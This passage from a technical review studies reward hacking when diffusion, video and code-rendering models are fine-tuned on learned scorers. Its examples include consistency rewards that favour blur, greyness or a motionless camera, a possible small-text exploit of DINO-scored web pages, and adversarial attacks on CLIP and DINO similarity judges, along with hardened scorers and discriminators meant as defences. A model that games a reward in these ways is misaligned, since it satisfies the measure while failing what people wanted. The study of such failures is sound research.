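Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts, until the scores levelled off. On held-out prompts, their score-only method reached an ImageReward of 0.845, and DRaFT reached 0.818. The LAION aesthetic score, which started at 5.783, rose to 5.918 with the score-only method and fell to 5.645 with DRaFT. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward, 1.290, but its pictures often had excessive detail and fine-grained noise. Human raters, five per comparison, compared pictures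 for 400 prompts and ranked the score-only method first, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth.

The comparison with DRaFT is informative because the two runs ended at nearly the same reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The score-only run also kept training on the generator's original task, using 12 million images that the aesthetic predictor had rated highly. DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues describe it, doesn't include this training, which could account for the higher aesthetic score and for much of what people preferred.

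In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score using DRaFT, ReFL and DDPO. DRaFT and ReFL scored high, but their images lost variety and drifted from the prompts. DDPO never reached a comparable score, and its images still quickly became similar to one another.

Another experiment limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic predictor. One method learned from the scores alone. The others used the queries to train a copy of the predictor and then followed the copy's gradient. All of them had a KL penalty.

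| Method | Learns from | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Gradient of the copy | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Gradient of the copy | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SQDF-UCB | Gradient of the copy | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

SQDF, the researchers' own method, takes the gradient at a quick estimate of the finished picture, gives the early denoising steps less weight and reuses pictures from earlier in training. It had the best result in every column, while the score-only method drifted far from the prompts even at the lowest aesthetic score. PPO's ImageReward varied a lot across its three runs, and researchers usually tune their own method most carefully. Still, the gradient-based methods differ more from one another in ImageReward than SEIKO does from PPO, so gradient access alone explains little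 here.

Theory also gives the hypothesis only partial support. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many score-only and gradient-based methods estimate the same target, the direction in which a change to a half-finished picture raises its expected reward. Score-only methods can do this because the scores of randomly nudged pictures are enough to estimate the slope of the smoothed reward. Their estimates are correct on average but noisy. Gradient estimates are less noisy, but many are biased at the early steps, where the method has to guess the finished picture from something close to pure noise. Lee and colleagues use this analysis to design faster methods of both kinds, but state that their improvements do not eliminate reward hacking.

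The smoothing is also the best reason to expect score-only training to give some protection against exploits, and RSA-FT tries to give gradient training something similar. But smoothing does not remove broad errors in the scorer. Policies trained only on scores learned to write the number of turtles into the picture, or to print the prompt in SVG, without using the scorer's gradients. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO for image generation also describes artifacts and oversaturated colours late in training while scores keep rising.

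Training through the scorer's gradients and training on its scores alone have failed in the same way when the reward favored pictures that compress badly. The score-only policy of Black and colleagues ended up producing pure noise. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differentiable version of JPEG, and too much training filled the pictures with fine texture at the expense of their content. One octopus had more than eight arms.

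Much of the apparent difference may be due to speed. A method that raises the reward 200 times faster reaches the overrated pictures sooner, so a comparison after equal training time will make it look worse. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that the KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards.

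If the level of reward matters more than the route to it, a designer can limit the level directly. *LeapAlign* (2026), a reward-gradient method, minimises

$$\max(0,\;\lambda-r(x_0))$$

instead of maximising $r$. A picture that scores above the threshold $\lambda$ then has no effect on the weights, so the policy gains nothing from pushing its score higher. The designer has to choose $\lambda$ low enough that ordinary good pictures can reach it, and an exploit that gets a bad picture up to the threshold still earns full credit.

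## Depth and feature-similarity scorers for video and rendered code

A preference scorer rates one picture at a time, so it can't detect that a door changes shape halfway through a video. A depth estimator can help because it estimates the door's position in space in each frame. Depth estimates and DINO features can also be used to score a program by the picture it draws. With these rewards, the policy often gains more from the gap between what the reward measures and what people want than from the scorer's mistakes.

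### From depth maps to a reward

If an estimator supplies the distance to a pixel and the position of the camera, that pixel corresponds to a single point in space. *MIRA*, a 2026 paper on videos of hands handling objects (unrelated to the noise-optimisation paper of the same name), sets out the calculation. For a pixel $q$ in frame $t$ with predicted depth $D_t(q)$, the point is

$$X_t(q)=R_t\,\big(D_t(q)\,K_t^{-1}\tilde q\big)+p_t$$

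Here $\tilde q$ is the pixel's coordinates with a 1 appended, $K_t$ describes the lens, and $R_t$ and $p_t$ give the camera's direction and position. The reward then takes four steps:

1. Predict the depth map and camera for each sampled frame. Networks such as VGGT do both at once.
2. Place the pixels of all frames, with their colours, in one shared point cloud.
3. Project the cloud back into each camera to get a second version of each frame.
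4. Compare the two versions. *MIRA* adds the mean squared pixel error to the LPIPS distance, and the reward is minus the average.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves half a metre sideways past a chair 2 metres away. The chair should shift by $500\times0.5/2=125$ pixels in the image. If it shifts by only 100 pixels and the estimator still puts it at 2 metres in both frames, the point cloud contains two chairs that don't quite coincide, and the reprojected frames show a double image.

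A generated video has no true scene behind it, so this reward can only measure whether the frames agree with each other. When generation starts from a depth map, a reward can check the output against that map. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator to turn depth maps into pictures and rewarded it when the depth predicted from the picture matched the original map. This comparison had a weight of 0.9, and a CLIP-based aesthetic score had the other 0.1. A picture of a blank wall would fail the comparison, although a video of one would score almost perfectly on agreement between frames.

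### Consistency at the expense of sharpness

In *LoGo*, Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained three video generators that take a starting image and a camera path. Failures in long videos are typically local. For example, a bookshelf appears from nowhere or a tree splits in two, while the rest of the scene is fine. A single reward for the whole video barely changes in response to such a fault.

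Their *local reward* therefore divides the point cloud into small cubes, about 3,000 for a typical video of 240 frames, and scores each cube separately. If $S_i$ is the set of pixels that land in cube $i$, its error is

$$e_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{(x,j)\in S_i}\Big[\alpha\,\|\hat I_j(x)-I_j(x)\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,|\hat D_j(x)-D_j(x)|\Big]$$

where $I_j$ and $D_j$ are the colours and predicted depths of frame $j$, and the hats mark the reprojected versions. Training then gives each patch of the video the average reward of the cubes visible in it.

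Used alone, the local reward made the videos much more consistent but less sharp and less vivid. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, since blurrier edges lower the depth error and greyer colours lower the colour error.

If the policy moves every colour a fifth of the way towards grey, all colour differences shrink to 0.8 of their size, so the squared colour error falls by 36% even though no object has become more stable. Blur also lowers the colour error. A sharp edge between black (0) and white (1) that is two pixels out of place adds 2 to the total squared error. If blur spreads the edge into a ramp ten pixels wide, the same displacement adds only about 0.37.

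The effect of blur on the depth error is less clear. The formula uses the absolute difference in depth, so smearing a misplaced edge leaves the total error unchanged. Blur would have to lower the error in some other way, for instance by making VGGT predict smaller jumps in depth. Ma and colleagues did not test this part of the explanation.

### Three remedies for the blur

The first remedy was to blend the local error with a global one, the average over all pixels and frames:

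$$r_i=\frac12+\frac14\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_{\text{local}}-e_{\text{local}}}{Z_{\text{local}}},-1,1\right)+\frac14\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar e_{\text{global}}-e_{\text{global}}}{Z_{\text{global}}},-1,1\right)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error and $Z$ is a scaling factor. A region with the best possible local term gets 0.75 if the whole video is average and 0.5 if the whole video is among the worst.

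The second remedy was to alternate between rewards, training the policy for some steps on consistency, then some on HPSv3 and some on how closely the video follows the requested camera path. The third, used only for the generator Lyra2, was to weight colour at 0.3 and depth at 0.7 instead of 0.5 each. Ma and colleagues did this "to reduce reward hacking", but they report no comparison with equal weights.

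They added the first two remedies one at a time on another generator, Lingbot2. In the table, PSNR measures in decibels how well frames match their reprojections. Higher is better, and a 3-decibel increase means half the squared error. VideoReward is a scorer trained on human preferences between videos, and none of the runs used it for training.

| Training on Lingbot2 | PSNR, VGGT | PSNR, Depth Anything 3 | VideoReward quality | HPSv3 |
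|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 16.0 | 0.21 | 5.09 |
| Local reward only | 19.2 | 18.2 | 0.32 | 4.47 |
| Local, alternating with HPSv3 and camera rewards | 19.2 | 18.3 | 0.38 | 4.94 |
| Local and global, alternating | 19.0 | 18.2 | 0.37 | 5.18 |

Alternation recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score, as one would partly expect from training on HPSv3. Blending in the global error then raised the score above its starting point. The reason is unclear, since greyer colours also lower the global error. Blending may help just by weakening the local reward.

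The VideoReward score rose even in the local-only run, where the pictures had visibly lost sharpness, so a designer who checked quality only with VideoReward would have missed the problem. VideoReward seems either not to detect the loss of sharpness or to give more weight to the improved consistency.

### Two depth estimators agree

The main results cover all three generators on TrajectoryBench, a set of 2,000 tasks that Ma and colleagues built. "Global" means the global error without the local one, and "LoGo" is the full recipe. Epipolar error measures how far matching points in two frames are from positions that a single rigid scene would allow.

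| Generator | Reward | PSNR, VGGT | PSNR, Depth Anything 3 | Epipolar error | Camera rotation error | VideoReward quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingbot2 | None | 16.9 | 16.0 | 1.507 | 13.2° | 0.21 |
| | Global | 18.0 | 17.1 | 1.306 | 11.2° | 0.31 |
| | LoGo | 19.0 | 18.2 | 1.111 | 8.9° | 0.37 |
| UniWorld | None | 17.6 | 16.8 | 1.260 | 13.8° | 0.39 |
| | Global | 18.3 | 17.5 | 1.195 | 13.3° | 0.37 |
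| | LoGo | 18.8 | 18.0 | 1.108 | 14.0° | 0.41 |
| Lyra2 | None | 18.4 | 17.7 | 1.550 | 7.9° | −0.23 |
| | Global | 19.4 | 18.6 | 1.396 | 7.6° | −0.21 |
| | LoGo | 19.7 | 19.0 | 1.352 | 7.5° | −0.19 |

VGGT supplied the depth maps for training, so a policy could in principle have learned to exploit its particular mistakes. Depth Anything 3 took no part in training, and it shows gains of almost the same size. On Lingbot2, PSNR rose by 2.1 decibels with VGGT and by 2.2 with Depth Anything 3, or roughly 40% less squared error. This makes an exploit specific to VGGT unlikely. (How independent an evaluator must be is a question for a later section.)

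However, the second estimator does not protect against blur and greyness, because they lower the colour error whichever network predicts the depth. Moving all colours a fifth of the way to grey would add 1.9 decibels to a colour PSNR. The epipolar error is a better measure here because it depends on where matching points lie, not directly on their colours. It fell by 26% on Lingbot2 but by only 12% to 13% on the other two.

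VGGT also measured the camera rotation error, and there Ma and colleagues report no second estimator. All the quality scores come from models too.

### A camera that hardly moves

A policy can also make its frames agree by showing nearly the same view in all of them. *WorldAlign* (2026) calls this a trivial solution, because the reprojection error falls even without consistent 3D structure. It adds a reward that penalises videos whose viewpoint changes too little. *VGGRPO* (2026) pairs its depth error, averaged over the three worst views, with a reward for smooth camera motion. A video whose camera hardly moves would probably score well on both.

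Ma and colleagues suspected a related effect when they varied the size of their cubes. With a large cube, the policy might avoid a penalty by turning the camera less, so that less of the bad region comes into view. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. The rotation error rose from 9.0° with cubes at the chosen size to 14.5° with cubes five times as wide, but was only 10.3° with cubes seven times as wide.

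Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlow*, provide the most detailed numbers on lost motion. Their reward also has to work when objects move, so it starts from *optical flow*, the distance and direction each pixel travels between frames. From the depth map and camera, they calculate the flow $F_{\text{rig}}$ that a motionless scene would produce, and compare it with the observed flow $F$:

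$$\bar E=\frac{\|F-F_{\text{rig}}\|}{\|F\|+\|F_{\text{rig}}\|+\epsilon}$$

The geometry score for a pixel is $(1-\min(\bar E,1))$ times a similar factor for depth. A second score is computed by shifting the first frame along the observed flow and comparing its DINOv2 features with those of the next frame, so it doesn't penalize a walking dog that still looks like the same dog. The reward is the mean of the two scores.

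A static video gets the maximum score from both scorers because both flows are zero and the features match exactly. Training includes a KL penalty with a small coefficient, but the reward has no term for motion.

Ackermann and colleagues trained the generator Wan2.1 with each score separately and with both together. MEt3R and Sampson error measure inconsistency between frames, so lower values are better.

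| Reward | MEt3R | Sampson error | Average flow, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.212 | 5.453 | 6.9 |
| Geometry only | 6.791 | 3.829 | 5.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 4.283 | 2.345 | 1.9 |
| Both | 4.594 | 2.709 | 2.6 |

The run with DINOv2 alone was the most consistent and had the highest aesthetic score (0.601, compared with 0.582 before training), but it also had the least motion. A designer who looked only at consistency and aesthetic score would have picked it. Replacing Depth Anything 3 with another estimator, Pi3X, had a similar effect on the full reward. MEt3R fell further, to 3.423, and average flow fell to 1.8 pixels. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a direct trade-off at this level of consistency.

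Ackermann and colleagues argue that the raw flow figures exaggerate the loss of motion, because an untrained generator's flow includes wobbling backgrounds and drifting textures. To separate real motion from these faults, they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to rate the quality of motion from 0 to 10. The ratings rose, for example from 6.0 to 6.5 on dynamic scenes with simple prompts. But they instructed Gemini to penalise distortion heavily and to give a clean, static video about 5, so a video can gain points by losing distortion even if it also loses wanted motion. They also warn that the reward may remove acceptable movement, such as a tent waving.

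Their reward can also use *confidence gating*. Depth Anything 3 estimates how reliable its depth is at each pixel, and the gate gives unreliable pixels less weight in both scores. This makes sense when the depth estimates for an unusual frame are poor, because the errors would otherwise add noise to the reward. But it could also give the policy a way to hide faults, since an inconsistent region is penalized less if it also lowers the estimator's confidence. Ackermann and colleagues list gating as optional and report no comparison with and without it.

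### Penalising blur directly

Since the consistency reward favours blur, a simple fix might be to penalise blur. Ge, Shen and colleagues (2026) considered such a penalty in *CamPilot* for a different purpose, to make videos follow a requested camera path more closely. Their scorer is a network that turns a video and its intended camera path into a 3D scene and renders that scene. If the video strays from the path, the parts of the scene don't fit together and the rendering comes out blurred.

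Ge and colleagues write that rewarding sharp renderings by penalising blur directly "easily leads to reward hacking issues". They say no more about it and report no experiment, so it isn't clear what the policy did. It could, for example, have added sharp-looking texture that doesn't belong in the scene. The policies that Black and colleagues rewarded for large JPEG files did something similar.

Ge and colleagues instead compared the rendering with real footage shot along the same path, using squared error plus 0.5 times LPIPS. Blurred or grey renderings differ from the footage, as do renderings with invented texture. The comparison covers only what the starting image shows, because the policy has to invent the rest and can't be expected to match the footage there. With this reward, the PSNR between generated and real videos rose from 21.57 to 23.77. Without the restriction to visible regions,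 it reached only 22.75.

The reward still introduced its own bias. Ge and colleagues found that training suppressed moving content, which the 3D scene inside the scorer can't represent. They count this as an advantage because their task is to film static scenes. The method also needs real footage for every training example, which a generator that works from text alone doesn't have.

### Programs scored by the pictures they draw

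A policy that redraws a given image always has such a reference. In *Coding DINO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that accepts images, to write programs that reproduce a picture or video. The program can be an SVG drawing, an HTML web page, or a 3D scene for Three.js or Blender. The policy can render its program up to six times per attempt, and can look at the result and revise.

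The reward compares the target with the final render. DINOv2 and DINOv3 each summarise both images as embeddings, and $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the resulting cosine similarities. For 3D programs, Depth Anything V2 also estimates a depth map for each image. Yu and colleagues subtract each map's median and divide by its typical deviation from the median, so only relative depth counts. With $Z$ and $\hat Z$ for the two adjusted maps and $N$ for the number of pixels, the depth score is

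$$d=\text{clip}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_x|Z(x)-\hat Z(x)|,\;0,\;1\right)$$

The reward is $(a_2+a_3+d)/3$ for Three.js and Blender and $(a_2+a_3)/2$ for everything else. For videos, it is the average over matching moments. The reward is zero unless the policy explicitly submits a program and that exact version has run and rendered completely.

Scoring failed attempts as zero strongly affects the advantages in GRPO. Suppose seven of eight attempts score around 0.76 and one fails and scores zero. The failure raises the standard deviation to about 0.27, so the advantages of valid attempts scoring 0.74 and 0.78 differ by less than 0.2. If all eight attempts are valid and spread evenly between those scores, the same two advantages differ by more than 3. Early training therefore mostly teaches the policy to submit working programs, and small differences in appearance matter more once failures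 are rare.

The share of valid submissions reached 100% within the first 30 updates. On VFIG-Bench, a test of SVG drawing, 49% of programs rendered before reinforcement learning and all did afterwards. The rendering setup takes the image size, viewpoint and timing from the target, which rules out the tiny-canvas exploit seen in earlier SVG training.

### What adding depth changed

Yu and colleagues trained two versions of the policy from the same starting point, one on DINO features alone and the other on DINO features plus depth. CC-HARD tests web pages, AnimWeb-Bench tests animated web pages, and 3DHarnessBench tests Blender scenes.

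| Measure | Type of program | DINO features only | With depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-HARD, pixel error (lower is better) | HTML | 32.33 | 24.20 |
| CC-HARD, TreeBLEU | HTML | 0.433 | 0.354 |
| VFIG-Bench, LPIPS (lower is better) | SVG | 0.213 | 0.162 |
| AnimWeb-Bench, CLIP similarity | Animated HTML | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| 3DHarnessBench, SigLIP2 similarity | Blender | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| 3DHarnessBench, distance between surfaces (lower is better) | Blender | 0.021 | 0.023 |
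| 3DHarnessBench, error in pieces, loops and cavities (lower is better) | Blender | 12.93 | 7.03 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that depth brings the clear gain, and suggest that it separates overlapping layers that DINO features blend together. But according to their appendix, web pages and SVG drawings get no depth score. If the appendix also describes these runs, the versions with and without depth had the same reward on HTML and SVG, where pixel error and LPIPS fell most clearly. On Blender scenes, where depth did count, two of the three measures barely changed, and the third varies a lot from run to run. The policy may have learned something from the 3D tasks that carried over to web pages, or the improvement may be ordinary variation between runs. The published table has no repeated runs to check for that.

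TreeBLEU measures what fraction of the nesting patterns in a page's HTML also occur in the original page's HTML. The fall from 0.433 to 0.354 means the code resembled the original code less, even though the pages looked more like the originals. Many different HTML structures can produce the same page, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a developer who has to maintain the page may care about its structure, and the reward depends only on the picture.

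The final model shows the same pattern. Its TreeBLEU is 0.353, compared with 0.421 for the untrained Qwen model. When the trained model writes its program in a single pass, without seeing any render, it scores 0.437, so the loss seems to come from revising the code to match the picture. On VFIG-Bench, the share of a drawing made of simple editable shapes also falls, from 0.790 after a single pass to 0.701 after revision.

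### Tests that use the reward's own encoders

Several of the benchmark measures use the same family of encoders as the reward:

- 3DHarnessBench reports similarity under DINOv2 and DINOv3, the two networks in the reward.
- On VFIG-Bench, one visual similarity score averages DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2.
- Code2Video-Compass, which tests programs that reproduce videos, uses DINOv3 for one score and DreamSim, which is partly built on DINO, for another.

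In Yu and colleagues' headline comparison, the model ranks first on 10 of 12 measures. Only one of the twelve, the DreamSim score, uses DINO features. The others include CLIP similarity, edge matching and the speed of moving elements.

3DHarnessBench also allows a rough check for inflated DINO scores. If the policy had learned to exploit DINO specifically, it should rank higher on the two DINO measures than on SigLIP2, an encoder outside the reward. It ranks eighth of eleven models on all three. The improvements over the starting model are also too broad to come from exploiting DINO alone. On DrawAI-Bench, for instance, an edge-matching score rose from 0.165 to 0.510.

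Having a target probably explains much of this, since blur and greyness would make the render less like it. The policy also has to write its picture as a program, which makes fine adversarial pixel patterns harder to produce than in a direct search over pixels.

Yu and colleagues do not report searching for bad renders that score highly or asking people to compare renders. The validation score they tracked during training rose from 0.724 to 0.762, but it is the same reward on 128 other targets, so it would also rise under reward hacking. The run had no KL penalty.

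Small text could allow an exploit because the DINO networks receive each image at 448 by 448 pixels. On a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, letters 12 pixels high shrink to less than 3, so a page with the wrong words in small print could score nearly as well as the correct one. The benchmarks show no general decline in text scores. On AnimWeb-Bench the text score rose from 0.351 to 0.761, but on DrawAI-Bench the trained model's text score fell from 0.873 when it wrote its program in one go to 0.817 after it revised the program to match the picture.

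## Scorers hardened in advance or retrained during the run

A designer who finds that a scorer overrates certain pictures can try to repair it by making it resistant to attack before the run and then freezing it, or by continuing to train it during the run on the pictures the policy is currently producing.

### Training on the worst nearby picture

The standard way to harden a network is *adversarial training*, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the results. For a network $f_\theta$ with loss $L$, pictures $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, it solves

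$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change $\delta$ that moves no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the picture with that change. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so in practice a few steps of projected gradient descent approximate it.

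CLIP has no fixed list of correct answers. An earlier method, TeCoA, used the class names from ImageNet, so that an attacked photograph of a dog still had to match "dog". Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, object that this can badly distort CLIP's behaviour on captions outside that list. Their own method, FARE, uses the original encoder's output as the target. If $e$ is the original encoder's embedding of the picture $x$, and $\phi$ is the copy in training, the loss for $x$ is

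$$\max_{z}\;\|\phi(z)-e\|^2$$

where $z$ can be any picture whose colour values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $x$. Each update has three steps:

1. Embed the picture $x$ with the original encoder.
2. Take 10 gradient steps to find a nearby picture $z$ that the new encoder places as far as possible from that embedding.
3. Adjust the new encoder to bring $z$ back towards it.

FARE needs no captions or labels. The unaltered picture is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a low loss also keeps its embedding close to the one from the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the CLIP score then changes little too, so a designer can swap the hardened encoder into an existing reward. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

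Hardening reduces accuracy somewhat on images that haven't been attacked. With its original encoder, LLaVA, the kind of model that misread the turtle pictures, averaged 76.2 across four captioning and question-answering tasks. The average fell to 71.1 with the encoder hardened at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and to 65.0 with the one hardened at $\varepsilon=4/255$. On images attacked with changes of up to 4/255, LLaVA scored 1.0 with the original encoder, 20.1 with the first hardened encoder and 26.3 with the second.

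### Hardened encoders as judges of similarity

Several rewards for rendered code depend on how similar two images look. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested hardened encoders on judging this similarity in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Each test item has a reference image and two candidates, and people have judged which candidate is closer to the reference. The encoder chooses the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Random guessing would match the human judgment 50% of the time.

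The NIGHTS test uses synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS uses small patches of photographs with various distortions. The attack altered only the reference image, by up to 4/255 per colour value. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, and LipSim is a network whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes.

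| Metric | Tuned on human judgments from | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | – | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | – | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | – | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | – | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
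| LipSim (most robust version) | NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| DreamSim | NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training made the encoders better at judging similarity between unaltered pictures, although it usually lowers accuracy on such pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses faint pixel patterns and leaves features such as shape, which people also rely on. The same encoders became worse at naming what a picture shows. Hardening might therefore improve a similarity reward but worsen a CLIP score.

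DreamSim was the most accurate on unaltered NIGHTS images, yet the attack reversed nearly all its correct answers. Even the hardened metrics did much worse than guessing on BAPPS under attack. For example, the accuracy of CLIP with FARE dropped from 74% to 19%.

### What a small radius covers

Results measured under attack cover only the attacks that researchers tried. Croce and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 1,000 steps and added one that uses only scores, and the results for CLIP with FARE hardly changed. LipSim, by contrast, offers a proof that no small enough change to a picture can reverse its choice, because its embedding can't change by more than the picture does.

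Both kinds of evidence cover only pictures close to a given picture. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, making the sky five brightness levels lighter exceeds the limit. Robustness also falls as the changes get larger. In a pornography-filtering test, CLIP with FARE recognised 88.6% of harmless pictures before an attack and 50.6% after changes of up to 8/255, twice its training radius. Attacks on the similarity test reduced accuracy to zero when the changes were large enough.

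A policy has no original picture to stay close to. It generates each picture from fresh noise, and training can change the composition, colours or subject. Like flattening the reward, hardening the scorer also leaves broad errors in place, such as giving credit to a picture with the prompt written across it.

Croce and colleagues ran one search that went far beyond the training radius. For each of 100 photographs, they started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels to match the photograph's embedding. With ordinary CLIP, the results looked like noise. Their average similarity to the photographs was 0.99 when measured with CLIP but 0.07 with DINO. With FARE, the results showed recognisable subjects and colours, and the average DINO similarity rose to 0.43.

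After hardening, a nearly unrestricted search therefore produced rough copies instead of noise, which is encouraging for a reward. But the hardened encoder gave those copies an average similarity of 1.00, so improving them would hardly have raised a policy's reward. Searching for an image to match a caption gave less realistic results than searching for one to match a photograph, possibly because of the modality gap.

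### Has anyone trained a generator on a hardened scorer?

The closest attempts are in *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), which hardened CLIP by a method similar to TeCoA, using ordinary captions, and put the hardened model into three existing programs that use CLIP to make or restyle pictures. One adjusts the curves of a drawing to raise its CLIP score. With ordinary CLIP, it produced meaningless drawings unless it scored many randomly altered copies of each one, while the hardened version worked without the copies. Another, CLIPStyler, trains a small network to restyle a single image.

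Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added a second training goal. At each step, they used the encoder's own gradient to build high-scoring images from random pixels, then trained the encoder to score those images lower. They tested the result with attacks of up to 2/255:

| Image | Ordinary CLIP, before → after attack | Their encoder, before → after attack |
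|---|---|---|
| Well-edited photograph | 0.30 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.10 |

The attack was designed to lower the photograph's score and raise the noise's, and ordinary CLIP ended up giving the noise the higher score. Ganz and Elad also used their encoder to steer a diffusion model while it generated pictures, but left that model's weights unchanged.

No published experiment seems to have trained a text-to-image generator's weights on an adversarially trained scorer. Croce and colleagues leave guiding generators to future work. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim flatten the reward without retraining it because they consider a robust preference scorer impractical, given the large model and labelled data it would need. FARE weakens that objection because it needs no labels. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP,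 so one could try FARE on their image encoders, but it is not known whether they would stay accurate.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends adversarial training to CLIP's text encoder but does not test attacks that change the image and text together. When a scorer is used as a reward, robustness to image changes matters more, because the policy normally can't change the prompt the scorer reads.

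### A discriminator on DINO features

Adversarial training prepares a scorer for attacks that the designer can simulate. The alternative is to train the scorer on what the policy produces. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, the reward comes from a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the policy's pictures from reference pictures. The policy is Stable Diffusion 3, and another generator, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference pictures per prompt.

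DINOv2 itself stays frozen, and only a small network $h$ on top of it learns. If $f$ is DINO's feature for the whole picture and $f_j$ its feature for patch $j$, the reward is

$$R(x)=0.7\,h(f)+0.3\,\frac1n\sum_{j\in S}h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The whole-picture feature captures the content and composition, and the patches capture texture and detail. The network $h$ learns by minimising a *hinge loss*, which for the whole-picture feature is

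$$\max\big(0,\,1-h(f_{\text{ref}})\big)+\max\big(0,\,1+h(f_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

The discriminator's loss pushes the scores of reference pictures above 1 and those of generated pictures below −1. Pictures already past those thresholds add nothing to the loss. The discriminator takes ten training steps for every GRPO step of the policy.

The theory of an ideal discriminator explains why this should make exploits less profitable. With the older logistic loss, the best possible discriminator gives picture $x$ the score

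$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $\pi(x)$ are the picture's probabilities among the references and under the policy. Suppose 1% of the references have a certain look. If 0.1% of the policy's pictures have it too, the score is $\log 10\approx2.3$. If the policy overdoes it and half its pictures have that look, the score falls to $\log 0.02\approx-3.9$. A frozen scorer would go on paying the same amount.

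The average of this score over the policy's pictures is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, so the ideal policy would reproduce the distribution of the references. In practice, the discriminator can use only the information in DINO's features, and it always lags slightly behind the policy.

The team adapted the method for two other rewards. In the PickScore run, they retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder, but only when the policy's pictures scored higher on average than the references. They left the text-recognition reward fixed and mixed it with the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and a reference, so that run had no adversarial scorer.

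### Comparisons with fixed rewards

People compared the resulting pictures with those from Flow-GRPO on frozen rewards and from the untrained generator.

| Reward | Compared with | Judged on | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO, frozen PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Text recognition and similarity to references | Flow-GRPO, text recognition | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
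| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |
| DINO discriminator | Untrained generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |

The retrained and frozen PickScore runs ended with almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 before training. Raters' preference for the retrained version therefore isn't just because it was optimized less for the reward. Both text-recognition runs had an accuracy of 0.91.

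The paper gives conflicting sample sizes. The main text reports 12 evaluators, 100 prompts per reward setting and 12,000 judgments over ten comparisons, or 1,200 per comparison. The appendix reports 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 judgments. A win rate of 72.4% is possible with 1,200 judgments but not with exactly 300, because 217 wins would give 72.3% and 218 would give 72.7%. With 100 prompts per comparison, the standard error is below 5 percentage points even if all the evaluators always agree, so all the win rates in the table are clearly above 50%.

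How much of the benefit comes from retraining the scorer is harder to determine. Of the two PickScore runs, only the retrained one used the Qwen-Image pictures. The frozen DINO run also used references, but it directly rewarded similarity to them, a different goal from being hard to distinguish from them. Access to good references can't be the whole explanation, because imitating them with ordinary supervised training did worse, and people preferred the discriminator run's pictures over 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics.

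Some of PickScore's bias also remained after retraining. The team reports that images from the run still tended to be of lower quality than the untrained generator's. According to the appendix, the policy's images scored above the references throughout training, which the team elsewhere treats as a sign of possible reward hacking.

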